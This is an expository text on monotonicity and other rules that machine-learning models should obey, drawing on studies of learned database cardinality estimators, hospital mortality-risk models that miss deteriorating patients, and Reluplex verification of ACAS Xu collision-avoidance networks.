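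*Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2021) compared five learned estimators with nine traditional ones on four real tables of 49,000 to 11.6 million rows. The learned models were more accurate as long as the data did not change. But when the researchers narrowed one condition in a test query from the range [320, 800] to [340, 740] and left the rest unchanged, the estimate from the learned model LW-XGB rose by 60.8%, even though the true count fell.

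### Five rules that follow from counting

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote down five rules that a user would expect any estimator to obey. The examples here use the table of orders.

| Rule | Example query | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Price from 320 to 800, then from 340 to 740 | The second estimate is no higher than the first |
| Consistency | Price from 100 to 500, split at 200 into two queries | The estimates for the two parts add up to the estimate for the whole |
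| Stability | Price from 100 to 500, submitted twice | Both estimates are the same |
| Fidelity-A | Price anywhere between the lowest and highest in the table | The estimated share of rows is 1 |
| Fidelity-B | Price at least 100 and at most 10 | The estimate is 0 |

True counts obey all five rules in every table because the rules follow from what it means to count, so there are no legitimate exceptions like the subsidised loan. Consistency here means additivity, which implies monotonicity if estimates are never negative. For example, the estimate for 320 to 800 must equal the sum of the estimates for 320 to 340, 340 to 740 and 740 to 800, so it can't be smaller than the estimate for 340 to 740. An estimator can be monotonic without being additive.

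Wang and colleagues then checked the five learned models:

| Estimator | Kind of model | Monotonicity | Consistency | Stability | Fidelity-A | Fidelity-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naru | Neural network that learns the joint distribution | Broken | Broken | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| MSCN | Neural network trained on queries | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| LW-NN | Neural network trained on queries | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
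| LW-XGB | Boosted decision trees trained on queries | Broken | Broken | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| DeepDB | Sum-product network that learns the joint distribution | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Naru, MSCN and LW-NN are neural networks. LW-XGB is not, so the 60.8% rise is not a neural-network failure, although LW-NN takes the same inputs and breaks the same four rules. DeepDB's "network" is a tree of additions and multiplications. The table shows only whether each model broke a rule, not how often or by how much. The results are also for each model's raw output, and a one-line check that returns zero whenever the lower limit exceeds the upper one would fix the Fidelity-B violations.

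The three models trained on queries break the rules because nothing in their training or use enforces them. Each receives a query as a list of numbers, including the limits of every range, and learns to match the true counts. Those counts are monotonic, but, as with the small network's five training points, that doesn't guarantee that the model will be. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) cites this case as evidence that a network can break a rule that all its training data obey.

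Naru can give different estimates for the same query. It learns the probability of each value in the first column, then of each value in the second column given the first, and so on. Multiplying these gives the probability of one exact combination of values. A range query can cover far too many combinations to add up, so Naru samples them at random, column by column, and the estimate varies with the sample. Wang and colleagues ran one query 2,000 times on a synthetic table of a million rows. The true count was 1,036, and the estimates ranged from 0 to 5,992. The second column in this table always equalled the first, which is a hard case for all five models, so the spread is probably wider than usual.

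This randomness also explains why Naru violates monotonicity and consistency. A narrower query can happen to draw a sample that gives a higher estimate. Fixing the random seed would make repeated runs agree, but it would not by itself stop a narrower query from getting a higher estimate than a wider one, since the two would still sample different values.

### Why DeepDB keeps the rules

DeepDB splits the rows into clusters and the columns into groups that it treats as independent, and stores something close to a histogram for each column. A small example shows why this is enough. Take a table with two columns whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with the second column always equal to the first. Suppose the model puts the rows below 50 in one cluster and the rest in another. For the query "first column in range R and second column in range T", the estimated share of rows is

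0.5·a₁(R)·b₁(T) + 0.5·a₂(R)·b₂(T),

where a₁(R) is the share of the first cluster's rows whose first column lies in R, b₁(T) is the same for the second column and T, and a₂ and b₂ belong to the second cluster.

Narrowing R can't raise a₁ or a₂, and every other factor is zero or more, so the estimate can't rise. Splitting R in two splits a₁ and a₂ into parts that add up to the original values, and the multiplications preserve this, so the two estimates add up to the original estimate. Ranges that cover everything give 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and an empty range gives 0. The calculation uses no random draws. This is a constraint by construction, since the rules hold whatever the histograms contain.

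They don't make the estimate accurate, though. In this example, no row has a first column below 25 and a second between 25 and 50, because the columns are equal, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one row in eight. More clusters would help here but would make the model larger. The real DeepDB also missed correlations in a test by Wang and colleagues, who added rows with different correlations to their largest table and gave each system 50 minutes to update and answer queries. DeepDB updated in time but did not capture the new correlations, and its error was about a hundred times that of one established database system.

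### What a violation costs

Wang and colleagues describe several problems that may arise in production, though they don't present them as recorded incidents. A user who adds a filter to a query expects it to run faster. With an estimator that isn't monotonic, the extra filter can raise the estimate, and the optimiser may switch to a slower plan. When an estimate is far off, developers can't easily tell whether the model is weak on that kind of query or there is a bug in the code or the training data. An engineer who reruns a customer's slow query on Naru may get a different estimate and fail to reproduce the slow plan.

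How strictly to enforce the rules is a matter of judgement. *NN4SysBench*, a collection of verification problems for neural networks used in computer systems, includes the monotonicity of cardinality estimates, but Lin, He and colleagues concede that many of its rules are "better-to-obey" rather than "have-to-obey". That seems right for monotonicity, since violating it can slow a query but does not make the answer wrong.

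### The same rule in conventional databases

Conventional estimators break monotonicity as well. Ba and Rigger (2024), in *CERT*, used the rule to look for faults in three widely used database systems, MySQL, TiDB and CockroachDB. Their method is a form of metamorphic testing:

1. A program fills a database with random tables and generates a random query.
2. It makes the query stricter with one or more of 12 rewriting rules, such as adding a filter or removing one side of an "or".
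3. It requests the plan for each query with the EXPLAIN command, which shows the estimated number of rows without running the query.
4. If the plans differ by at most one operation, it compares the estimates. A higher estimate for the stricter query counts as a potential fault.

In one case, CockroachDB estimated that a left join would return fewer rows than an inner join of the same tables on the same condition, which is impossible. An inner join returns every pair of rows, one from each table, that meets the condition. A left join returns those pairs plus every row of the first table that has no match. The tables had 13 and 5 rows, and 12 of the 13 matched every row of the second table, so the inner join would return 60 rows and the left join 61. CockroachDB estimated 60 for the inner join but only 20 for the left join, because of an error in how it handled "or" conditions. After the developers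 fixed the error, the estimate for the left join was also 60, and a larger query that contained the join ran 20% faster.

Ba and Rigger reported 13 distinct faults. Developers fixed two, confirmed nine and put two aside for later. One fault had been known for about ten months, and a developer proposed a fix three days after receiving the new test case. About 0.2% of the generated queries broke the rule.

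The method could also have found older faults. In one, MySQL estimated a single row for a query for the largest entry in a column. Adding a filter raised the estimate to 500,190, because MySQL used an index poorly and planned to scan the whole table. In the original bug report, the query took 3.02 seconds with the filter instead of 0.01.

Step 4 skips pairs with very different plans because developers don't regard their estimates as comparable. In one CockroachDB example, the tables had two and four rows, and the system assumed that a filter keeps a third of its input. For the looser query, it joined the tables and then filtered the result, giving an estimate of (2 + 4)/3 = 2 rows. For the stricter query, it filtered the four-row table before joining, giving 4/3 + 2, or 3 rows after rounding. The stricter query's higher estimate breaks monotonicity, but the developers accept this as a side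 effect of planning. Because step 4 skips such pairs, the 0.2% leaves out some breaches.

Ba and Rigger note that their test would work on any estimator, including a learned one, but suspect that fixable faults would be hard to find in learned estimators. A developer could trace the wrong estimate in CockroachDB to faulty logic and correct it, whereas a trained network computes its estimate from thousands of weights, none of which is wrong on its own.

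### Training a network to respect the order

Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *MonoM*, measured how often MSCN breaks the rule and tried to remove the violations through training. They compared pairs of queries that differ only in the range of one condition, such as films made between 1880 and 1968 and films made between 1880 and 1967. A pair scores 1 if the estimate for the wider range is at least as high as the other, and 0 otherwise. (The printed definition swaps the two queries, but the rest of the paper makes the meaning clear.) The MonoM score is the average over all pairs. It can be computed without running the queries, because the ranges alone show which estimate should be higher.

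For training, they add a penalty to the usual prediction error. With w₁ and w₂ as the widths of the two ranges and e₁ and e₂ as the estimates, each pair contributes

[S(D(w₁, w₂)) − S(D(e₁, e₂))]².

One choice for D is the relative difference, D(a, b) = (a − b)/max(a, b). S is a sigmoid, S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−cx)), which is near 1 for positive x and near 0 for negative x when c is large. The two terms nearly cancel if the estimates are in the same order as the widths; otherwise the pair adds about 1. The penalty is the average over 5,000 pairs, multiplied by a weight λ.

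They tested the results on 90,028 other pairs from a film database. The table also gives the median q-error, the factor by which an estimate is too high or too low.

| Weight λ | Pairs in the right order | Median q-error |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 90.4% | 5.105 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 4.467 |
| 1 | 92.4% | 5.232 |
| 10 | 92.4% | 5.130 |

The ordinary network got nearly one pair in ten wrong. This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.2% for conventional databases, because the queries and tests were different. The penalty helped only a little, and even the best network trained with it failed on about 6,800 pairs. At λ = 0.1 the median error fell by 12.5%, which Yi and colleagues attribute to less overfitting, but the 75th-percentile error rose from 14.0 to 15.1. At λ = 1 and λ = 10 the median error rose by about 2.5% and 0.5% (the paper misprints both as small fractions of a percent). For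 each λ, Yi and colleagues reported the most monotonic of several networks they had trained with different settings. If they chose it using the test pairs, as seems likely, the results somewhat overstate the small gains in monotonicity.

The shape of the penalty may be part of the problem, because the penalty can stay flat as a violation shrinks. Suppose the wider query gets an estimate of 1,000 and the narrower one 1,100. With c = 10,000, a value Yi and colleagues used, S is practically zero for this pair and the penalty is 1. Lowering the second estimate to 1,050 leaves the penalty at 1, so training gets almost no signal that the estimate improved. The penalty that Liu and colleagues used for credit and reoffending data grows with the size of the violation.

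A high score on sampled pairs does not guarantee monotonicity. Wei and colleagues seek a guarantee by repeating the counterexample retraining described earlier until a verifier proves that the slope never has the wrong sign. They obtained verified networks for five applications in computer systems, with test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. *Monotonic Cardinality Estimation of Similarity Selection* (2020) instead presents an estimator designed to be monotonic from the start, for searches for records that resemble a given one.

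Yi and colleagues call violations of rules like monotonicity a significant barrier to using learned estimators in production. In *Bespoke-Card*, Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that traditional estimators are still more common in production, but they give other reasons: learned models take a lot of resources to train and run, and the available ones can't handle common conditions such as text patterns. If they are right, better monotonicity alone won't make learned estimators widely used. They instead have AI coding agents write an estimator for one database as an ordinary program. On a standard set of join queries, this cut the median q-error from 190.5 to 11.5 and total running time by 33%. Such a program could also break monotonicity, but a developer could read the code to find out why.

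## Hospital risk models that miss deteriorating patients

Some hospitals use models to estimate each patient's risk of dying and to alert staff when that risk rises. Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025) cites research finding that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted predictive models, most often to forecast the course of inpatients' health. Doctors take for granted the rule that the estimate goes up when a patient gets worse.

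In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) tested whether types of models common in medical research predict higher risk as a patient's condition worsens. In many of the models, the predicted risk barely changed when a vital sign became life-threatening, and some gave a sicker patient a lower risk.

### The models and the data

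The study used four public data sets.

| Data set | Records | What the models predict | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, intensive care | 21,139 | Death in hospital, from 48 hours of measurements | 13.2% |
| eICU, intensive care | 30,681 | The same | 11.5% |
| SEER, breast cancer | 248,751 | Survival for five years | 12.7% |
| SEER, lung cancer | 205,555 | The same | 84% |

Four of the models were neural networks. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the 48 hours in order and keeps a running summary. The channel-wise LSTM first processes each of the 17 measurements separately. The transformer compares all the hours with one another. The multilayer perceptron, a plain network with two hidden layers, was used for the cancer data. The main other models were logistic regression and three methods that combine many decision trees: random forest, AdaBoost and XGBoost.

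Each hospital model outputs a risk between 0 and 1, and a risk above a threshold (0.22 for the LSTM trained on MIMIC-III) counts as an alert. In his doctoral dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies*, Pias (2025) reports that one model trained on these data recognised 88.7% of the survivors but only 57% of the patients who died. Ordinary testing had therefore already shown a weakness, but not which conditions caused it.

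### Building test patients

A held-out set contains few patients with, say, very slow breathing, so Pias and colleagues made such patients from real records:

1. They picked five patients who had survived and whose vital signs were steady and, on average, in the healthy range.
2. They found the lowest and highest value of one vital sign anywhere in the data.
3. For each whole-number step between these limits, they generated 48 hourly values that fluctuated around it.
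4. They put these values into the survivor's record, left everything else unchanged and ran the model.

They also changed vital signs in pairs and six at a time. This produced 177,507 test patients, of whom 126,950 had six altered vital signs and 7,075 had one. The large total is a little misleading because nearly all of these patients are variants of the same five people.

The researchers labelled a test patient "death" if the patient's vital signs stayed in a critical range, so the model passed that test only if it raised an alert. Two doctors reviewed 18 of the test patients, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges for healthy people.

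### Results by condition

The table shows how the two LSTMs trained on MIMIC-III responded when a single vital sign changed.

| Condition | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing too slow | No recognition | No recognition |
| Breathing too fast | Much larger rise than the channel-wise LSTM | Slight rise, to 0.05 on average |
| Body temperature too low | Much larger rise than the channel-wise LSTM | Slight rise, to between 0.01 and 0.08 |
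| Body temperature too high | No recognition | No recognition |
| Blood sugar too low or too high | No recognition | Almost no change |
| Blood oxygen too low | No recognition | Almost no change |
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) | Rises at both ends | Small response at one end only |
| Diastolic blood pressure (the lower reading) | Stays very low | Small response at one end only |

Logistic regression responded to low blood oxygen and high blood sugar, but it detected danger at no more than one extreme of any vital sign. None of the three models raised an alert for slow breathing or low blood sugar. The transformer was more responsive than the LSTM, but it too missed high temperature.

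Across the critical-range tests that changed one vital sign, logistic regression was right 37.7% of the time, the LSTM 37.8% and the channel-wise LSTM 22.4%. When several vital signs were changed together, logistic regression was right 6.2% of the time, the LSTM 45.7% and the channel-wise LSTM 69.3%.

These percentages depend on the labels, which are debatable. A patient with moderately high blood sugar and otherwise healthy readings may well have a risk of death below 22%, in which case the model should not raise an alert. A model that always raised an alert would also score 100% on these tests. The shapes of the curves are stronger evidence. If the predicted risk stays flat from the lowest recorded blood sugar to the highest, the model is missing a response it should have, wherever one draws the line between safe and critical.

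### Scores that move the wrong way

The Glasgow Coma Scale gives a cleaner test because only low scores signal danger. It scores a patient's eye responses from 1 to 4, verbal responses from 1 to 5 and motor responses from 1 to 6, with lower scores meaning a more severe loss of consciousness. Ordinary monotonicity therefore applies, so a lower score should never reduce the predicted risk.

The channel-wise LSTM broke this rule. It gave a risk of 0.58 to a patient with an eye score of 4, a motor score of 3 and a verbal score of 5, but a risk of only 0.01 when the motor score was 1. The LSTM had a similar fault. It gave a patient with eye and motor scores of 1 a much better chance of survival than a patient with eye and motor scores of 2 and the same verbal score. Logistic regression did best here, with consistent estimates of at least 0.3 for severe cases.

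The linear model did worst on synthetic patients with six vital signs in their high critical ranges. Pias and colleagues made each of these patients from a healthy survivor's record, and the model gave every one a lower risk than the original survivor. They trace this partly to negative coefficients on 13 of the 17 measurements, including temperature. The LSTM raised its risk estimate for only two-thirds of the 12,694 cases, and the channel-wise LSTM for over 90%.

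The cancer models had similar faults. When only the tumour size was changed in a survivor's record, the breast-cancer network raised no alert at any size. It raised alerts for 74.4% of cases with the most extensive spread to lymph nodes, but for none with less spread. Among test cases made from patients who had died, it flagged 65.8% at grade 3 and 63.9% at grade 4, although grade 4 cancer is more aggressive. The data contain 81,749 grade 3 cases and only 3,002 grade 4 cases, which may explain the reversal. When tumour size, lymph nodes and grade were all at severe levels, the network flagged at least 90% of cases.

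### Following the slope of the risk

Changing vital signs by hand requires someone to choose which ones to change. Pias and colleagues also used gradient ascent, which calculates the changes from the LSTM itself:

1. Start with a survivor's record x, to which the network gives a low risk f(x).
2. Calculate the prediction error for the label "survived". With the error measure used in training, this is L = −log(1 − f(x)).
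3. Calculate the slope of L for each entry in the record. Training uses slopes for the weights, but here the weights stay fixed.
4. Replace x with x + η·∂L/∂x, where η is a small step size. To test one vital sign, change only that one.
5. Repeat, so that the record moves towards the point where the network would raise an alert.

L grows exactly when f(x) grows, so each step raises the predicted risk as steeply as possible.

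In one case from Pias's dissertation, the survivor's breathing rate started at 20.49 breaths a minute, evidently an average over the 48 hours, and reached 42.40 after 218 steps. Two doctors who saw the resulting time series put the risk of death at 0.90 and 0.60. Three copies of the LSTM, trained from different random starting weights, gave 0.11, 0.15 and 0.22, so only one reached the threshold. The channel-wise LSTM gave 0.11 and missed the case. Logistic regression gave 0.32 and raised an alert.

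The main results include nine cases like this, each with one worsening vital sign. The LSTM detected five, the channel-wise LSTM four and logistic regression two. The LSTM's figure is hard to interpret because in all nine cases one of its three copies ended at 0.22 or 0.23. The search seems to have stopped when that copy reached the alert threshold.

The size of the change needed in a vital sign is more informative. In three further runs, the search lowered blood oxygen to 0%, which no living patient could have, and the LSTMs still predicted risks of only 0.01 to 0.15. The search moves towards an alert, so it was not designed to find such failures. A falsification search for missed patients would keep the vital signs in a critical range and minimise the predicted risk.

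The researchers also looked inside the LSTM with a neural activation map. They fed in the test patients for one vital sign and recorded the output of each of the 16 units in the last LSTM layer, scaled between 0 and 1. The map uses colour to show how each unit's output changes as the vital sign goes from critically low to critically high. The final risk depends only on these 16 outputs, so if none of the colours change, the risk can't change either.

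Most units hardly reacted to blood sugar or diastolic pressure. Several changed sharply at temperatures between 36 °C and 34 °C, or at about 40 breaths a minute. The researchers averaged the outputs within each range. The averages for normal and critical ranges mostly differed by 0.01 to 0.04, but the difference reached 0.14 to 0.16 for low temperature and fast breathing. The map helps locate the failure, which happens before the network's final step, but doesn't show why training produced it.

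### What the figure of 66% counts

The abstract of the study states that the hospital models "fail to recognize 66% of the injuries" in the synthesised cases. Press accounts describe this figure in different ways:

| Account | What it takes the 66% to be |
|---|---|
| Axios | Injuries that could lead to a patient's death |
| Virginia Tech's *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025) | Critical injuries that would go unnoticed in hospitals if the current models were in use |
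| Becker's Hospital Review's *AI models struggle to detect patient deterioration* | Cases with critically abnormal vital signs and other signs of severe decline |

The study's main text doesn't repeat the figure or show how the researchers calculated it. For the hospital models, it uses the word "injury" only for the coma-scale tests, and Pias's dissertation rewords the figure as 66% of the "test cases involving injuries". The figure is therefore most likely the average share of coma-scale cases that the models got wrong. This is not certain, because the miss rate in the single-vital tests is also close to 66%. Averaged over the three models, the accuracies given above imply misses of 67.4% in those tests and 59.6% in the multi-vital tests.

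On any of these readings, the figure is based on invented patients, who don't occur in the same proportions as real ones. It therefore doesn't show that two-thirds of deteriorating patients in a real hospital would go unnoticed. The models were also trained for the study and weren't products in hospital use.

### A rule with two sides

A rule that risk must rise with every vital sign would be wrong, because breathing can be too slow as well as too fast. Blood acidity is similar: *Enhancing Fairness and Performance in Machine Learning Models* (2024) cites evidence that both low and high pH go with higher mortality in critically ill patients. The right rule is monotone on each side of a normal range. If the range runs from a to b and the other inputs stay fixed, then

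- for v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ a, f(v₁) ≥ f(v₂), and
- for b ≤ v₁ ≤ v₂, f(v₁) ≤ f(v₂).

A vital sign with two critical ranges should have a U-shaped risk curve. The LSTM and the transformer produced one for systolic blood pressure but for no other vital sign of this kind. Logistic regression can't produce one from an untransformed measurement, because its output moves in only one direction as the measurement rises.

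However, a flat line satisfies both conditions, so a model that ignores blood sugar would pass a check for two-sided monotonicity alone. The specification must also require predicted risk to rise between the normal range and each critical range.

The methods used for credit scores can handle the two-sided rule after a small change to the inputs. Two numbers, ReLU(a − v) and ReLU(v − b), replace the vital sign v and measure how far it lies below or above the normal range, a to b. If the normal range is 12 to 20 breaths a minute, a patient taking 6 gets the pair (6, 0) and a patient taking 36 gets (0, 16). The risk should never fall when either number rises, which is ordinary monotonicity. This works only if the model doesn't also receive v itself or summaries of it. Someone also has to choose a and b, and the normal range may differ between patients.

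### When the records teach the wrong direction

A rule that every doctor accepts can conflict with the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard example. In the 1990s, a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a different model, which learned readable rules from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

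The pattern in the records was real, because doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and often sent these patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so good that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it could have denied asthma patients the care that had kept their death rate low. The project's researchers worried that the neural networks had learned this pattern and others like it that the researchers couldn't see, so they used logistic regression instead.

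Caruana and colleagues later fitted a model with a separate curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs. It also predicted a lower risk for asthma patients, but doctors could see this and correct it. Deleting asthma from a neural network's inputs might not fix the problem, because other inputs, such as related symptoms, can carry the same information.

The rule "asthma doesn't lower the risk" describes a patient's risk without special treatment, but the records show deaths after treatment. A model that breaks the rule can therefore predict the recorded outcomes correctly. Correcting it may make it less accurate on held-out data from the same hospitals, so testing on such data can't reveal the problem.

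Treatment may also explain some of the flat curves that Pias and colleagues found. Intensive care staff usually correct low blood sugar quickly, so it may be only weakly associated with death in the records. Pias and colleagues attribute the curves mainly to the scarcity of critical values in the training data, but they also note that individual vital signs were fairly similar in patients who died and those who survived, which successful treatment could produce.

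Once hospitals act on a model's predictions, their records can become even less reliable for training. Michigan Medicine's *Findings underscore the need to track individuals affected by machine learning predictions* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical-care admissions. In the simulation, retraining a model on data collected after its introduction could help at first but could then make it worse, because care prompted by the model had changed how patients' symptoms related to their outcomes.

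### Whether the test patients are realistic

The obvious objection to the study is that some of its patients could not exist. A person who takes five breaths a minute for two days is unlikely to keep a healthy heart rate and normal blood oxygen. The six-vital cases raise the same problem. In one that the doctors reviewed, systolic pressure was 52, heart rate 21 and blood oxygen 34%. *Predicting Acute Clinical Deterioration with Interpretable Machine Learning*, an emergency-care study, treats recorded heart rates below 25 and blood oxygen below 40% as invalid. By that standard, four of the six such patients in Pias's dissertation have at least one invalid reading. The breast-cancer tests also included tumours up to 986 mm across.

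Pias and colleagues measured how unusual their patients were with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the values in one data set would have to shift to match another. The distance from the original hospital data was 33.4 for the multi-vital tests, compared with 12.4 between ordinary training and test records. They concede that poor results are somewhat expected after such a shift, but argue that the failures are still unacceptable in a clinic because the cases represent conditions that could occur in real life and that a deployed model would have to handle.

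The reply is convincing for only some of the cases. A model doesn't need to respond properly to 0% blood oxygen, but one of the two reviewed patients without invalid readings had a systolic pressure of 223, a heart rate of 117 and blood oxygen of 68%. Both doctors put the risk of death at 0.50, while the LSTM gave 0.117, well below its alert threshold. Because the LSTM did not respond properly to low blood oxygen, a real patient whose slow breathing caused blood oxygen to fall might still not trigger an alert. The coma-scale violations require no extreme values, only combinations of scores that doctors use every day.

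### Attempts at repair

Giving the model more examples of deaths did not help much. Pias and colleagues tried reweighting the patients who died and adding records with SMOTE and AdaSyn, which interpolate between existing ones. Most blind spots remained, and some of the model's responses got worse. Interpolation can't produce values more extreme than those already in the data.

In his dissertation, Pias instead adds medical rules to the training objective, using a penalty that trains the model to raise its predicted risk around known critical thresholds for vital signs such as blood sugar, breathing rate and systolic pressure. The share of dangerous cases the model recognised rose by 7% on the full blood-sugar test set and by 27% for critically high blood sugar. He reports that accuracy on ordinary data did not fall. Because the penalty encodes much the same rules as the synthetic tests, the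 improvement shows that a network can learn those rules, but not that more real patients would survive. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, he combined a decision tree written from medical knowledge with a trained model and reports a 4% improvement in early-detection accuracy.

Another option is to check fixed medical rules first and use the model only for patients who pass. Hospitals already have hand-written scores of this kind, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which combines blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. But as *MEWS++* points out, such scores usually have thresholds low enough to catch most emergencies, and the resulting false alarms can make staff slower to respond. Any repair therefore has to be judged by its false alarms as well as the dangerous cases it catches.

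Pias and colleagues also suggest that a clinical language model could act as the first filter, because it has probably learned from medical text that a very low coma score is dangerous. They add that researchers would have to measure how far such models can be trusted before relying on them. In 2025, Virginia Tech reported that the group had begun testing language models on urgent tasks such as detecting sepsis.

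## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks that give the wrong advice

Pias and colleagues could only test the hospital models on a sample of invented patients. Researchers could use exact proofs to check a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision, because these networks are small.

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored it in a lookup table. The table needs more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft computers (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table, which need less than 3 megabytes. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed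 as well as the table in simulation.

### The networks and their rules

The system uses seven pieces of information about an encounter between its own aircraft and another, the intruder:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder, in feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
| ψ | Heading of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading |
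| v_own, v_int | Speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second |
| τ | Seconds until the aircraft lose their vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advice |

The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five kinds of previous advice, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees a second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

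Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. In plain words, property 3 is that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the advice must be a turn. With angles in radians and s for the scores, it reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then min(s_weak left, s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right) < s_clear.

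Property 8 applies when the vertical separation is large (τ = 100) and the previous advice was a weak left turn. If the intruder is behind on the right and flying in nearly the same direction, the network must either continue the weak left turn or give the all-clear:

if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds lie between 600 and 1200,

then min(s_clear, s_weak left) ≤ min(s_weak right, s_strong left, s_strong right).

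Earlier safety checks of the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for the networks.

### Solving by cases, but only when necessary

A ReLU takes in a number b and outputs a number f. If the unit is on, b ≥ 0 and f = b. If it is off, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the whole network is linear, and looking for a counterexample means looking for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, does this efficiently. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so solving a linear problem for each pattern is infeasible.

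Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", avoids most of these patterns by treating b and f as separate variables that may disagree for a while:

1. It writes the violation as a list of conditions and uses simplex steps to satisfy the linear ones.
2. If a unit then has f ≠ max(0, b), it changes one of the two numbers to match the other, and repairs any linear condition that this upsets.
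3. If the same unit has needed five repairs, it splits the problem into one case with the unit on and one with it off.
4. Along the way it tightens the bounds on the variables. A unit whose b can no longer be negative must be on, so it needs no split.
5. If all conditions hold at once, the numbers are a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, there is none.

A network with two ReLUs, adapted from an example by Katz and colleagues, shows both outcomes. The ReLUs receive b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, and their outputs are f₁ and f₂. The network's output is y = f₁ + f₂, which is the absolute value of x.

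Suppose the rule is that y stays below 0.5 for x between 0 and 1. A counterexample is then an x in that range with y ≥ 0.5. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To keep y = f₁ + f₂, it raises f₁ to 0.5. The first unit is now inconsistent, because b₁ is still 0, so the solver raises b₁ to 0.5 as well. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, x becomes 0.5 and b₂ becomes −0.5. The second unit is consistent, because b₂ is negative and f₂ is 0, so the solver has found a counterexample at x = 0.5 without splitting.

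Now suppose the rule is that y stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The rule is true, but interval bounds can't prove it, since they allow both f₁ and f₂ to reach 1 and so give y ≤ 2. Repairs don't help either. With f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, for example, the first unit needs x = 1 and the second needs x = −0.5, so repairing one keeps breaking the other. The four possible patterns are:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that fit | Output | Highest output |
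|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x | 1 |
| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Off | Off | x = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reluplex needs only one split, on the first unit, to prove the rule. If the first unit is on, x is at least 0, so b₂ can't be positive and f₂ must be 0. The output is then x, which is at most 1. If the first unit is off, f₁ is 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case allows an output of 1.5.

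On the aircraft networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. But Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their proof shows that a network can encode any 3-SAT problem, a kind of logic puzzle known to be hard. For example, if p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) computes the logical "or", which is 1 when at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The annual verification contest described by Ladner and colleagues uses a similar construction to catch faulty verifiers, with 100 networks that encode puzzles whose answers the organisers already know.

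### What the solver found

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the all-clear scores at most 1,500 | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
| 2. Same situation: the all-clear never has the worst score | Violated by 35 networks, proved for 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close ahead and approaching: advise a turn | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
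| 4. Intruder close ahead, flying away but slower: advise a turn | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: all-clear | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network | Ran out of time |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: all-clear or weak left | Violated by 1 network | 11 hours |
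| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: all-clear | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

The network for a previous weak left turn and τ = 100 broke property 8. The counterexample was a real error by the designers' own standard, because the network's advice differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown this kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

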